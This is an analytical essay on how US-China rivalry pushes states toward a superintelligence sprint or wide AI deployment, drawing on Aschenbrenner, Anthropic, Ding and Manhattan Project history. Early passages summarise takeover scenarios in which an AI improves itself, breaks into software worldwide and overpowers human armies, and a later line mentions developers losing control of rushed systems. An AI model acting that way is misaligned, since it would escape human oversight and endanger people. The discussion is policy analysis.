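# How great-power rivalry shapes the pace and scale of AI development

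## What choice does rivalry put before a state?

Great-power rivalry in artificial intelligence is the competition among powerful states, above all the United States and China, to build the most capable AI systems and make the most use of them. It affects both the pace of AI development (how fast the most capable systems advance) and its scale (how much money goes into AI and how many systems run). Pace and scale both depend on advanced chips, electricity and skilled engineers, which are all scarce, and a chip in use for one job is unavailable for another.

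A government that fears its rival has to decide how to use its chips. It can put most of its resources into reaching superintelligence before the rival does, or into running large numbers of existing AI systems across the economy and the armed forces. The wiser choice depends a good deal on how dangerous it would be to reach superintelligence second.

### AGI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as a capable human. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all of them. AGI would give a state extra workers, such as engineers, intelligence analysts or drone pilots, while superintelligence might do things that no number of human workers could. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky (2022) summarises how the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined such a system could do research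 to improve itself, break into software all over the world, and develop weapons cheap and powerful enough to overwhelm human armies.

There is no agreed threshold for AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets it at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper adapts psychologists' tests for people to score models on ten equally weighted abilities, with 100% meaning AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Both scored zero on storing new long-term memories, though GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics. Newer models have long since replaced both, so the scores mainly illustrate the method.

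A government could easily misread such a score. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that it measures cognitive ability and does not directly predict automation or economic effects. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares rival definitions, points out that the definition behind the score leaves open whether it is enough for a system to perform well when prompted. A ministry that plans to replace staff would want to know, because a system that waits for a person to set each task still needs that person.

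### One stock of chips

Compute is the processing power of AI chips. Developers use some of it for training, in which the chips process enormous amounts of data and adjust the model's internal numbers until it performs well. They also use it for inference, which is running the finished model to do work.

In *Carl Shulman on Dwarkesh Podcast June 2023* (2023), the researcher Shulman contrasts software, which its owner can copy freely, with hardware, where every extra unit costs money. A state that has trained a model can store as many copies as it likes, but its chips limit how many it can run at once, and those chips could be used to train a larger model instead.

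Training and inference can partly replace each other. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation from the research group Epoch AI, treats training as a fixed cost and inference as a variable one. A small AI model given a lot of inference can match a larger one given less. But if a task is too complex for the small model, no amount of extra inference will help, and the only way to automate the task is to train a larger model. So a state that stops training altogether also limits what its deployed systems can do.

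The choice between a concentrated push and wide deployment, however, does not match the split between training and inference. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) lists several uses of compute besides training and serving customers, including research experiments and running models in-house to automate research. Public estimates of how laboratories divide their chips vary widely. A thousand copies of a model designing better AI are doing inference, but they contribute to the concentrated push. If they succeed, and the better AI then takes over the research and improves on itself, the result is recursive self-improvement. A state therefore has to decide both how many copies to run and what work to give them.

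### Karnofsky's arithmetic

Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, aimed to show that AI systems no cleverer than people could still overpower humanity through sheer numbers. Although he was not writing about rival states, the calculation is a useful way to see how many AI systems a stock of chips can run.

Karnofsky's calculation starts from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimated the computing that human-level AI would require. He assumed that the first such system arrives around 2036, that training it takes 10³⁰ operations (single steps of arithmetic), and that each copy then needs 10¹⁴ operations a second to run. The computing used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so this is roughly 320 million years of work, which Karnofsky rounded to 300 million. Hardware that supplies 10³⁰ operations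 a year could instead run about 320 million copies for that year. That is over a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and between 5 and 10% of the world's working-age population.

Karnofsky's sum gives the whole stock to running copies. Suppose that a state splits it in half instead. About 160 million copies run for the year, and 5 × 10²⁹ operations remain for training a successor. For any other split, let *s* be the share of the stock that goes to running:

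- copies at work for the year = *s* × 10³⁰ ÷ (10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷)
- operations left for training = (1 − *s*) × 10³⁰

These historical figures are only illustrative. The answer scales with its inputs, so if a copy needed 10¹⁵ operations a second, the central estimate in Cotra's report, the 320 million would fall to 32 million. It is also unclear what should count as one worker. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (2025) used several methods to estimate how many workers the hardware then running OpenAI's models could support. Dividing the hardware's processing power by an estimate of the human brain's gave about 100,000. Comparing the amount of text GPT-5 produced in a day with the amount of thinking a person does gave 80 million. After also considering how much text GPT-5 needed to finish software tasks of known length, Epoch AI settled on 7 million, with a 90% interval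 of 400,000 to about 300 million. These workers could do only the tasks AI could already do, which in 2025 fell well short of most people's whole jobs.

Even so, the estimate suggests that the same chips could make a small difference to an economy but multiply the AI research workforce many times over, provided that the copies are good enough for the work. Seven million extra workers would add little to a world workforce of billions, but the frontier AI companies had only around 10,000 employees between them by Epoch AI's rough count, and not all of those were researchers.

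### Two ends of a range

The half-and-half split also shows why few states would want to use all their chips for training or all of them for running copies. Suppose the successor needs ten times as much training as the original, or 10³¹ operations. Training it would take twenty years with half the stock and ten with all of it. Holding back a tenth of the hardware to keep 32 million copies at work would add only about one year to the ten. With a fixed stock of chips, training is far too slow under any split, and speeding it up takes more hardware and more efficient methods.

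Deployed systems can help supply the money and data that frontier development needs. Karnofsky expected AI workers to earn money that would buy or rent more hardware, and to research how to get more out of each chip. Epoch AI notes that millions of copies of a model could learn from their interactions with the world and share what they learn, which would let them pick up missing skills quickly. A better frontier model in turn makes every deployed chip more useful. A concentrated push and wide deployment are therefore the ends of a range, and most real policies will fall between them.

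Governments can move along that range more freely than companies can. A company that stops selling its models soon needs investors to pay for its next training run. A government can fund years of training through taxes or borrowing if its leaders think the danger is great enough.

### What rivalry adds

A firm with no competitors would face the same split and could settle it by asking which use of a chip pays better. Rivalry adds fear, which political scientists usually explain through the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the example of the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any such fleet could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies. German trade and colonies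 were therefore vulnerable whatever Britain intended.

A large stock of AI chips poses a similar problem, and arguably a worse one, because a rival can at least recognise a fleet for what it is. A data centre that runs software for hospitals this year can train a new model next year, and a rival watching from outside may see only the building and its power supply. Wide deployment is in theory the less threatening strategy, but it leaves a state with the same hardware that a push would require.

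Jervis argues that the severity of the dilemma depends mostly on how much a state would suffer if it held back and its rival did not. A state that could withstand the harm can wait to see what its rival does and then respond, but one that could not has to act on mere suspicion. His example is the American argument over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought that if the Soviet Union got the weapon first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain." People who disagree today about a concentrated push to develop AI are very often disagreeing about whether a state could withstand a rival's lead, and much less about chips.

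A state would find it unbearable for a rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all others. Bostrom coined the term in 2014, and *Counter considerations on AI arms races* quotes his original wording, which includes the phrase "complete world domination." Advocates of racing tend to leave implicit the premise that AI could give one of today's superpowers such a lead, and the post states that premise separately.

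Whether a technology gives a state a decisive advantage depends on what its rivals have. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an encyclopaedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) applies this to AI, arguing that a very advanced system might be decisive against rivals who have only today's models but not against rivals who are only slightly behind. On this view, the size of a state's lead matters more than whether it gets there first.

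If a state gained such a lead, it could take world politics "from anarchy to hierarchy", in the words of *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). Anarchy here means the absence of any authority above states, the condition from which Jervis's dilemma arises. The state that came second might lose its independence, which Jervis treats as the worst consequence of being exploited. A government can fear this outcome even if it thinks it unlikely.

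### Karnofsky's workers in a world of conflict

Karnofsky had pictured hundreds of millions of AI workers doing research and making money in a world much like that of 2022. *Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario*, a 2022 forum post, imagined the same workers in a world where two blocs, one led by the United States and one by China, would be racing to develop human-level AI or steal it. Each bloc might see the other's sole possession of it as close to a threat to its existence. The United States had just restricted China's access to semiconductors when the post appeared. At 2021 prices, 10³⁰ operations would have cost about $10 trillion, a tenth of the world's annual output, which the post gave as another reason to expect governments to drive and fund the work.

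Once training ends, the AI's owner has a vast amount of hardware free, and may also have idle engineers, costly datasets and specialised software. The author argued that rivalry would shift AI workers from civilian science to weapons, resources and territory. They might run mines and oil platforms, fly drones that keep an adversary out of an area, or watch over the home population. The first state to reach human-level AI would have it to itself for perhaps six months to two years, a range the author borrowed from another of Karnofsky's essays. A new medicine takes ten to fifteen years to reach the market, so its benefits would arrive long after the monopoly had ended and would be spread widely.

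Drones and robot miners are also easier to manage in large numbers than knowledge workers, because each drone or miner does much the same job as the others. Knowledge workers have to do their tasks in the right order without getting in one another's way, and no organisation has ever had to absorb millions of them within a year. The author conceded that science might split into independent pieces more easily than this suggests, and that AI managers could supervise AI staff.

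The short monopoly also affects whether a state pursues superintelligence. A leader that does not know how long its lead will last has a strong reason to make it permanent while it can. It could do so by accumulating territory, resources and arms. The author speculated that it could instead press on from human-level AI to superintelligence to establish a more lasting dominance, though a footnote adds that it might stop well short of that if it judged a smaller lead sufficient. The same pressure could therefore lead a state to pursue superintelligence or to stop well short of it. The state in second place is also under pressure, and the author expected it to adopt whatever design worked soonest, with little regard for safety.

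The author described the post's main conclusion as weakly held and the post as a non-specialist's view. Its argument rests on incentives, without historical cases or data to test it. It also assumes that human-level AI arrives as one enormous system at one moment. If ability improves gradually instead, armies and firms have years to learn how to use it, as the author acknowledged, and states face many smaller decisions rather than a single large one. *Trajectories to 2036*, a follow-up by the same author, describes several different paths. In the original post, the author was least certain about the number of AI workers, and could not say what, apart from a sprint for superintelligence, a state in such a world would gain from a billion of them that it would not already have from a few hundred million.

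## Why might rivalry push a state toward superintelligence first?

The case for a sprint to superintelligence rests on three claims: once AI can do AI research, a small lead over a rival will grow; a large lead gives its holder a decisive strategic advantage; and a rival with that advantage would use it. On this view, a state should reach superintelligence before its rival does.

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, gave an influential version of this argument in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. Later that year a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a race to AGI. In May 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a paper in which it started from similar fears but gave different advice.

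### How a lead of months could become decisive

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes how a small initial lead could grow rapidly through recursive self-improvement once one side automates AI research.

The faster AI improves, the more progress a six-month lead represents. AI capability has no single unit, but suppose it did, and that two states follow the same path six months apart. If capability doubles every year, the leader's systems are about 1.4 times as capable as the follower's. If automated research cuts the doubling time to one month, they are 64 times as capable once both states are improving at that speed. Aschenbrenner therefore thought a lead of mere months could be enough, since it might separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones.

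Anthropic's *2028* (2026) gives a more gradual version of the argument, based on chips. A laboratory with more compute can run more experiments and find more efficient methods, which get more out of every chip. The cycle speeds up as AI models take over part of the research.

A lead does not help a state that cannot keep its secrets. In 2024, Aschenbrenner thought security at American laboratories was so poor that China could steal the key algorithms, or even the trained parameters of a finished model, and start its own process of AI self-improvement. If China then took fewer precautions, it might overtake the United States.

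Aschenbrenner used the 1991 Gulf War to argue that a short lead in superintelligence could decide a war. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in numbers. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributed the result to the coalition's technological lead of 20 to 30 years. He expected superintelligent researchers to fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten years of progress per year, a lead of two or three years would match the coalition's.

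On this view, even a nuclear arsenal would not protect the loser. Aschenbrenner imagined sensors that find the quietest submarines, swarms of mouse-sized drones that sabotage warheads, and robot factories that build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. Nobody has built any of these on the scale the argument requires, and he conceded that unknown limits and frictions could slow progress.

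Iraq is also an awkward example, because beating an army is easier than controlling a country. *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, by Mateusz at the research group Convergence Analysis, lists Iraq with Vietnam and Afghanistan as places where the United States was far stronger than its opponents and still failed to get the government it wanted. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, likewise argues that AI "wonder-weapons" would not remove important limits on turning military power into political results. A state with superintelligence might be able to destroy a rival's forces well before it could govern the population.

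### What a rival would do with it

Aschenbrenner wrote that he did not know the Chinese Communist Party's intentions and relied instead on its record, including its detention of a million Uyghurs, its suppression of Hong Kong and its aim of taking Taiwan. He also argued that superintelligence would remove the usual checks on a dictator. Soldiers and police can refuse orders or join a coup, but perfectly obedient robots would not, so a regime that had them might never fall.

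Anthropic similarly notes that repression has always needed human enforcers, and gives examples of how China already uses AI. Security agencies in Xinjiang have used facial recognition and biometric data to monitor the population, and the armed forces have used models from the Chinese company DeepSeek to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. These examples are good evidence that the Chinese government will use AI for repression and war, but much weaker evidence that it wants superintelligence or would use it to dominate other great powers. When Mateusz looked for such evidence in early 2025, he found that the government was mostly interested in specific applications.

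The argument does not need certainty about China's intentions, however, because the loser might never recover its independence.

There is also a safety argument for a state to reach superintelligence first. Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to be hard to control, and thought its developers might have to pause for six months in the middle of self-improvement, or move much of their compute to safety research. A country with a two-year lead could do that and stay ahead, but one with a two-month lead could not. He dismissed a treaty as too easy to break. In the 1980s each superpower kept thousands of warheads, so secretly building a few more would have gained it little. If a few months' lead in AI were decisive, a state that broke a treaty with a secret crash programme could gain a decisive advantage.

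A state can lengthen its lead either by moving faster or by slowing its rival down.

### Speed up, or slow the rival?

The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI). All twelve commissioners approved the report, which called on Congress to fund multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also called for AI equipment to receive a "DX rating", which puts a project's orders first in line under the US system of defence priorities. The report's definition of AGI includes surpassing the sharpest human minds at every task, which is closer to superintelligence.

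The recommendation came with little detail or evidence. Tong noted in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* that it included no specific investment strategy. Mateusz cites the journalist Garrison Lovely, who pointed out that the report offered no evidence that China meant to develop AGI to gain a decisive advantage. The Commission's own summary describes China as developing AI for economic growth and military uses such as unmanned systems and data processing. It also puts the United States ahead in models and total compute.

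The Commission reasoned that whichever country leads in technologies with first-mover advantages will tip the balance of power. A year later it recommended a large quantum programme on similar grounds, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025). Governments could apply this reasoning to almost any important technology. Recursive self-improvement would make AI a special case, but the recommendation does not mention it.

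Anthropic mostly wants to slow China down. In May 2026 it estimated that American models were at least several months ahead, and thought the United States and its allies could extend this lead to 12 to 24 months by 2028. They would do this by stopping chip smuggling, closing off Chinese firms' access to American chips in foreign data centres, and preventing unauthorised distillation of American models. Anthropic also wants democracies to adopt AI faster at home and sell more of it abroad, but it does not ask for a government crash programme. It warns that if the two countries were nearly level, companies would feel pressure to release models without proper safety checks and governments would hesitate to regulate them.

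The paper also objects to the word "race", because there may be no point at which one side has won for good. It ranks the intelligence of a country's models as the most important of four areas of competition, ahead of adoption at home, distribution abroad and political stability during the economic transition. Even so, it accepts that China could make up for slightly weaker models by deploying them faster and more widely, which is a large concession to the case for wide deployment.

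Aschenbrenner and Anthropic both have money at stake. Aschenbrenner founded an investment firm focused on AGI, and Anthropic competes with the Chinese labs it wants to restrict. This is a reason to discount their confidence, though whether the argument is right does not depend on who makes it.

### Does it follow that a state should race?

Mateusz breaks the case for an American race into four claims:

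- It is possible to build AI that would give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage.
- It would be good for the United States to get that advantage first, other things being equal.
- The United States can build such AI soon enough to justify the investment.
- Trying to build it is the best option for the United States, even after its rivals and allies react.

A person could accept the first three and reject the fourth. The first three treat the United States as if it were acting alone, but an American project might lead China to start its own, sabotage the American one or even attack. When the United States built the first atomic bomb, the Soviet Union responded with its own arsenal, and the spending went on for decades. In *AI Is Not the New "Manhattan Project"*, the economic historian Adam Tooze (2026) cites an estimate that the United States spent about $5.5 trillion on the nuclear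 arms race between 1940 and 1996. The first bombs cost about $20 billion in similar dollars, less than half a percent of that total.

A state can also win a race and end up less safe than before. Suppose a race lowered the United States' chance of avoiding catastrophe over the next decade from 95% to 80%, and China's from 90% to 60%. The United States' advantage over China would grow from 5 points to 20, but both countries would be in more danger.

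A race to superintelligence could backfire in several ways. Developers in a hurry might lose control of their systems. The side that expected to lose might strike first. The winner might concentrate so much power in a few hands that it damaged the democracy the race was supposed to protect. Mateusz adds that a decisive advantage might be out of reach, a possibility that gets less attention. Both sides would then have more dangerous armed forces, but neither could dominate, much as in the Cold War.

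The danger of a first strike is particularly hard for advocates of racing to dismiss, because it follows from their own premise that superintelligence will be decisive. The more certain a government is of this, the more reason it has to attack before its rival builds one. Aschenbrenner acknowledged that the incentives for such strikes would be "tremendous", at least at first.

Advocates usually reply that China will race whatever the United States does. Aschenbrenner expected Chinese leaders to notice when AI began to replace software engineers and American companies began to build trillion-dollar computing clusters. If he was right, forgoing a national project would do little to prevent a race, because the progress of private American companies would already have alarmed China. If Chinese leaders instead respond mainly to the American government's actions, announcing a crash programme could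 create the competitor it was meant to beat. China's apparent lack of interest in early 2025 is consistent with both accounts, since neither requires China to have started racing by then.

Racing is easiest to defend when the rival has already committed to a push for superintelligence and there is no good way to slow it or bargain with it. Mateusz finds that most advocates of racing say little about what the United States should do once it is ahead. Aschenbrenner proposed a settlement in which China would accept limits on proliferation in return for a share of the benefits and a promise of non-interference. But China would have to trust that promise after losing the power to enforce it.

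### The Manhattan Project and the German decision

American officials have taken up the Commission's comparison. In February 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" (Gibbons 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). The history is useful here mainly because two enemies knew the same physics, but only one tried to build a bomb during the war.

German chemists discovered nuclear fission in the winter of 1938–39. According to the historian Mark Walker, the American and German programmes had achieved similar results as late as the summer of 1942. After both governments reviewed the work that year, the United States decided to build factories and Germany decided to continue small-scale research.

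The Manhattan Project was cheap by the standards of the war. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* estimates that it cost about $20 billion in 1996 dollars through August 1945. That was roughly 0.6% of the total war cost of about $3.3 trillion, and less than a third of what the United States spent on tanks. Most of the money went to industry. By the end of 1945, two uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had taken 52% of the project's budget, while the Los Alamos laboratory that designed the bombs had taken only about 4%.

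The Manhattan Project strained particular resources much more than it strained the country's finances. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in *The Manhattan Project*, reports an estimate that in 1943 the project was using over half of the Army's construction labour and steel. About 500,000 people worked on it at some point, almost 1% of the civilian workforce. A country with enough money could still have lacked the builders. Developing superintelligence might likewise take a small share of national income but most of a country's advanced chips.

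The planners also did not know how much they were committing to spend. Isegoria's *It was much less than our total over-all spending in a normal week* (2025) quotes the memoir of General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project. When Groves got the job in September 1942, people expected the project to cost less than $100 million. That year the scientific administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant recommended an effort costing $400 million. The final cost was about $1.9 billion in the dollars of the time, nearly five times Bush and Conant's figure, and the United States could absorb the overrun without losing the war.

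Germany had much less room for error. Its Army Ordnance office concluded in early 1942 that nuclear research could not affect the outcome of the war, and handed it to a civilian council. Wellerstein describes this as a choice about resources and risk by people who thought a bomb was feasible but expected to win soon without one. Walker puts more weight on the stalled invasion of the Soviet Union, which had shown that the war economy needed reorganising. Wellerstein's account suggests more confidence in Berlin than Walker's does, but in both, a weapon that might take years to build had little appeal.

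That June, the physicist Werner Heisenberg expressed his doubts to the armaments minister, Albert Speer, and a military delegation, according to the Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb*. He had nonetheless used the rivalry to keep his funding, telling political leaders that Germany should continue its research because the Americans were probably working on nuclear weapons. Fear of a rival kept the research funded, but it wasn't enough to get factories built.

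American fear of a German bomb peaked at almost the same moment. *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (Wellerstein, 2015) quotes a June 1942 memo by the physicist Arthur Compton, who had no access to intelligence on the German programme. He warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was making no real progress, but General Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, would not rely on that. Late in 1944 the scientific head of an Allied mission sent to investigate reached the same conclusion. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave Los Alamos because of it. The United States had spent more than two years racing a competitor that had dropped out, and it then used the bombs on Japan, which had no nuclear weapons.

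Germany was right about the timing. Even with American resources, the bombs were not ready until after Germany had surrendered. Wellerstein thinks the whole war could easily have ended before they were ready if the project had taken a few more months. He also stresses how unlikely the American decision to build the bomb was. Leading American scientists were sceptical until British colleagues persuaded them, and Bush took the plan to President Roosevelt with almost no outside review. The success of the Manhattan Project is therefore weak evidence that crash programmes are a good bet, though it is better evidence that a rich state can afford a failed one.

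Much depends on whether a government expects war or superintelligence first. If it expects a war within two years, it has good reason to use its chips for systems that already work. If it expects superintelligence in that time, a push to build it looks much more attractive. In 2024 Aschenbrenner noted that forecasts of AGI and of China's readiness to invade Taiwan were both clustering around 2027, which would have made the choice especially hard. An AI push does have one advantage over the wartime gamble, because a failed attempt at superintelligence would still leave behind better models, whereas most of a half-built bomb factory is useless to an army.

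A state that cannot tell which will come first can pay to keep its options open. Between 1939 and 1941, the United States did this by spending only about $15 million on fission research, equal to six days of the Manhattan Project's average spending in 1944. RAND recommends a broader version for superintelligence, called "Freedom of Action" (summarised in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 473*). The United States would spend now on tracking frontier AI at home and abroad, developing ways to verify agreements and preparing for crises, without committing to one path.

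### One national project or several firms?

A state that pushes toward superintelligence must also choose whether to run the project itself or leave it to companies. Aschenbrenner (2024) predicted some form of US government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, arguing that "No startup can handle superintelligence." A single project could pool the country's chips. If five firms own equal shares and each trains its own frontier model, no training run can use more than a fifth of the total. A government could also impose military secrecy, which would help prevent the theft that worried Aschenbrenner.

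A national project might also find it easier to slow down. A firm that pauses for safety loses customers to domestic competitors, whatever China is doing. A national project with a two-year lead over China would have no domestic competitors and could use some of that lead for testing.

Some supporters of public control care more about accountability than about China. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, objects to letting oligarchs control such a dangerous technology. Gibbons compares the heads of the leading AI companies with the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch, because each can make a decision that may eventually harm millions of people. But her comparison is also a warning about nationalisation, which could transfer these decisions from several company heads to the president alone.

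Competing firms fund AI development with private money. Tooze notes that AI grew out of search engines and advertising, and that technology companies first paid for it with their own cash before turning to Wall Street. The Manhattan Project, by contrast, had nothing to sell and depended on the state. A government that took over the AI companies would have to replace their investors or keep selling their products. It would still rely on foreign suppliers: Anthropic credits the American lead in compute partly to companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands.

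A central project can try several ideas at once, though people often argue that competition produces a wider range. The Manhattan Project explored four ways of enriching uranium and ended up running three of them in sequence. The first plant raised the share of uranium-235 from 0.72% to 0.86%, the second raised it to 23% and the third to 84%. The project had all but abandoned the fourth method, the centrifuge, by 1944, and German and Austrian scientists working in the Soviet Union perfected it after the war. When a country has a single project and that project gives up on an idea, there may be nobody else in the country who can continue it.

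A national project is also more provocative than a private one. Rivals can interpret a company's new data centre as a commercial investment, but would find it hard to see a state programme to acquire superintelligence that way. This is a serious drawback if China's leaders base their own decisions on what the American government does.

In RAND's eight scenarios for how AGI development might turn out, the United States may gain or lose from either centralised or decentralised development, depending on other assumptions. Mixed arrangements are also possible. The Commission wanted to pay existing companies, and the Manhattan Project itself relied on industrial contractors and more than two dozen universities. A government could leave the AI firms in private hands and decide only how large a training run to allow, when to pause and which models to release. The firms would keep their investors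 but would be much less willing to spend billions on a model the government might not let them sell.

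## Why might rivalry favour many deployed systems instead?

A state that fears its rival could instead deploy the AI it already has in as many factories, offices and army units as possible. Its leaders might do so because they think using a technology widely matters more than inventing it, or because they expect to fight before anyone builds superintelligence.

### Ding's theory of rising powers

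Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes the economic case in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). The book is about general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer. These keep improving for a long time, have uses in most industries, and work best once people redesign other technologies to fit them. Ding argues that the country that spreads such a technology most widely through its economy becomes more productive than its rivals and can overtake them, even if it did little of the inventing.

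An older theory holds that a great power rises by dominating a "leading sector", a new and fast-growing industry. *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reviews the historical cases that Ding uses against this theory. In the first industrial revolution, Britain trained many engineers, partly through night lectures at mechanics' institutes, and they brought machinery into many industries. Germany made the famous breakthroughs in chemistry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States pulled ahead economically as its manufacturers adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts. Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s, so under the leading-sector theory Japan should have overtaken the United States. It never did, and computers spread further through the American economy, where productivity surged in the 1990s.

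Ding thinks the deciding factor was the supply of ordinary engineers, which depends on education and training. A government that accepted this would put more effort into training people to install AI in hospitals and warehouses, and less into guarding its best laboratory's secrets.

The theory does not automatically favour China, although the Chinese government promotes AI adoption. Ding thinks the United States is better placed to spread AI. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an essay from Ding's newsletter ChinAI, notes that Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate, even though China has strong cloud companies. Graylin, a technology executive and fellow at the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, is more impressed by China. *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* describes Chinese companies as deploying "good enough" AI on a huge scale, and cites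 a chatbot with over 100 million daily users. But a popular chatbot is weak evidence on Ding's theory, which is about whether firms become more productive.

### Why spreading a technology takes so long

Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor saved little energy. The large gains came after they rebuilt their plants so that each machine had its own motor. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, find a similar delay in armed forces, which took decades to adopt electricity for radio, searchlights, submarines and gun control. A country can be the first to use a new weapon and still fall behind. Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, but its electrical industry was too weak to exploit electricity across the whole military. Russia took until 1930 to generate as much electricity per person as Britain had in 1910.

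This delay makes the theory hard to use for policy. Drezner points out that if a shift in power begins decades before anyone can see it, few politicians have a reason to act in time. Drezner also objects that the theory leaves out politics, since spreading a technology creates losers who may resist it. A third objection is that general-purpose technologies are hard to recognise in advance. Ding replies that researchers can get an early indication by counting how many different fields of patents use a technology's vocabulary. Recognition is less of a problem for AI in 2026, because it already writes software, guides drones and sorts intelligence reports.

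David Kang, another reviewer, has a simpler explanation for Japan's failure. Japan had far fewer people than the United States, so its economy was never likely to grow as large. China has four times as many people as the United States and could match its total output with only a quarter of the output per person. Ding answers that efficiency matters as well as size. In the early 1990s Japan's GDP reached about 71% of America's, and 85% per person. China's GDP is now around 65% of America's, and China is much further behind in efficiency. Ding's reply is fair, but Kang's point still weakens the Japanese case, because we would expect the same result from either a smaller population or slower adoption of computers. Ding also tests the theory statistically on a larger group of countries, which partly addresses this problem.

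AI might also spread faster than earlier technologies. Wei and Solingen ask whether it could drive its own adoption, since it replaces workers. An AI system might redesign a factory around itself, which a steam engine could not do. In ChinAI, Ding concedes that recursive self-improvement could speed up AI's spread, but he is sceptical. He describes an OpenAI experiment in which AI wrote all the code for a software product. The team of three engineers had to reorganise their work around the AI, and for a time they spent every Friday cleaning up poor output. Ding infers that a whole economy or army would need years to make similar changes. However, this was one small team, and better models may need less cleaning up.

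If Ding is right about the delay, a state that expects a crisis within five years cannot count on economic growth from AI arriving in time, so it needs another reason to deploy AI now.

### If war comes first

A weapon that arrives after a war ends cannot help win it. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance of war each year and expects superintelligence in five years. The chance that war comes first is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If superintelligence is only two years away, the chance is 19%. If the government instead puts the yearly risk of war at 3%, the chance is only 14% even over five years. These figures are illustrative, but they help explain why two governments with the same forecast for AI could reasonably choose differently. Germany reasoned in a similar way about the atomic bomb in 1942. The 2022 forum post about human-level AI in 2036 also predicted that a threatened state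 would put its AI workers into weapons and territory.

An army also cannot use a new model as soon as a laboratory finishes it. According to Graylin, certification for sensitive American military work can take more than a year. Graylin cites reports that American forces planned operations in Iran in 2026 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was by then 20 months old. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, also reports that Claude supported those operations, but does not name the version. If both are right, the United States has the world's leading AI companies but used a model in war that those companies had long since surpassed. It could probably certify models faster in an emergency, but commanders would then have to rely on a system that few of their staff had tested or trained with.

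### What happened in Ukraine

Most of the evidence on AI weapons comes from the war in Ukraine. A pilot usually steers a small attack drone through a video link, which jamming can cut before the drone reaches its target. An onboard AI module lets the pilot lock on to a target from about a kilometre away, after which the drone steers itself. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 report from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that this raises the hit rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. Ukrainian units could then destroy a target with one or two drones instead of eight or nine. The report draws on interviews with officers and with manufacturers, who have a product to sell, so the true improvement may be smaller.

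AI-guided drones were rare in 2024, when Ukraine began buying 10,000 of them and built nearly 2 million drones in total. Breaking Defense (2025) reported an estimate by the analyst Kateryna Bondar that the armed forces wanted to raise the AI-guided share from 0.5% to at least half during 2025. The article's figure of a twelve-fold gain in killing power seems too high. If half of a fleet becomes four times as likely to hit, the whole fleet gets about two and a half times as many hits. To get near twelve, Ukraine would also have to buy several times as many drones.

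Ukraine did buy more drones. Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores* puts the country's output at 4 million in 2025 and its target for 2026 at 7 million. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that Ukraine set aside about €30 billion in 2026 to buy 9 million drones, an average of roughly €3,300 each.

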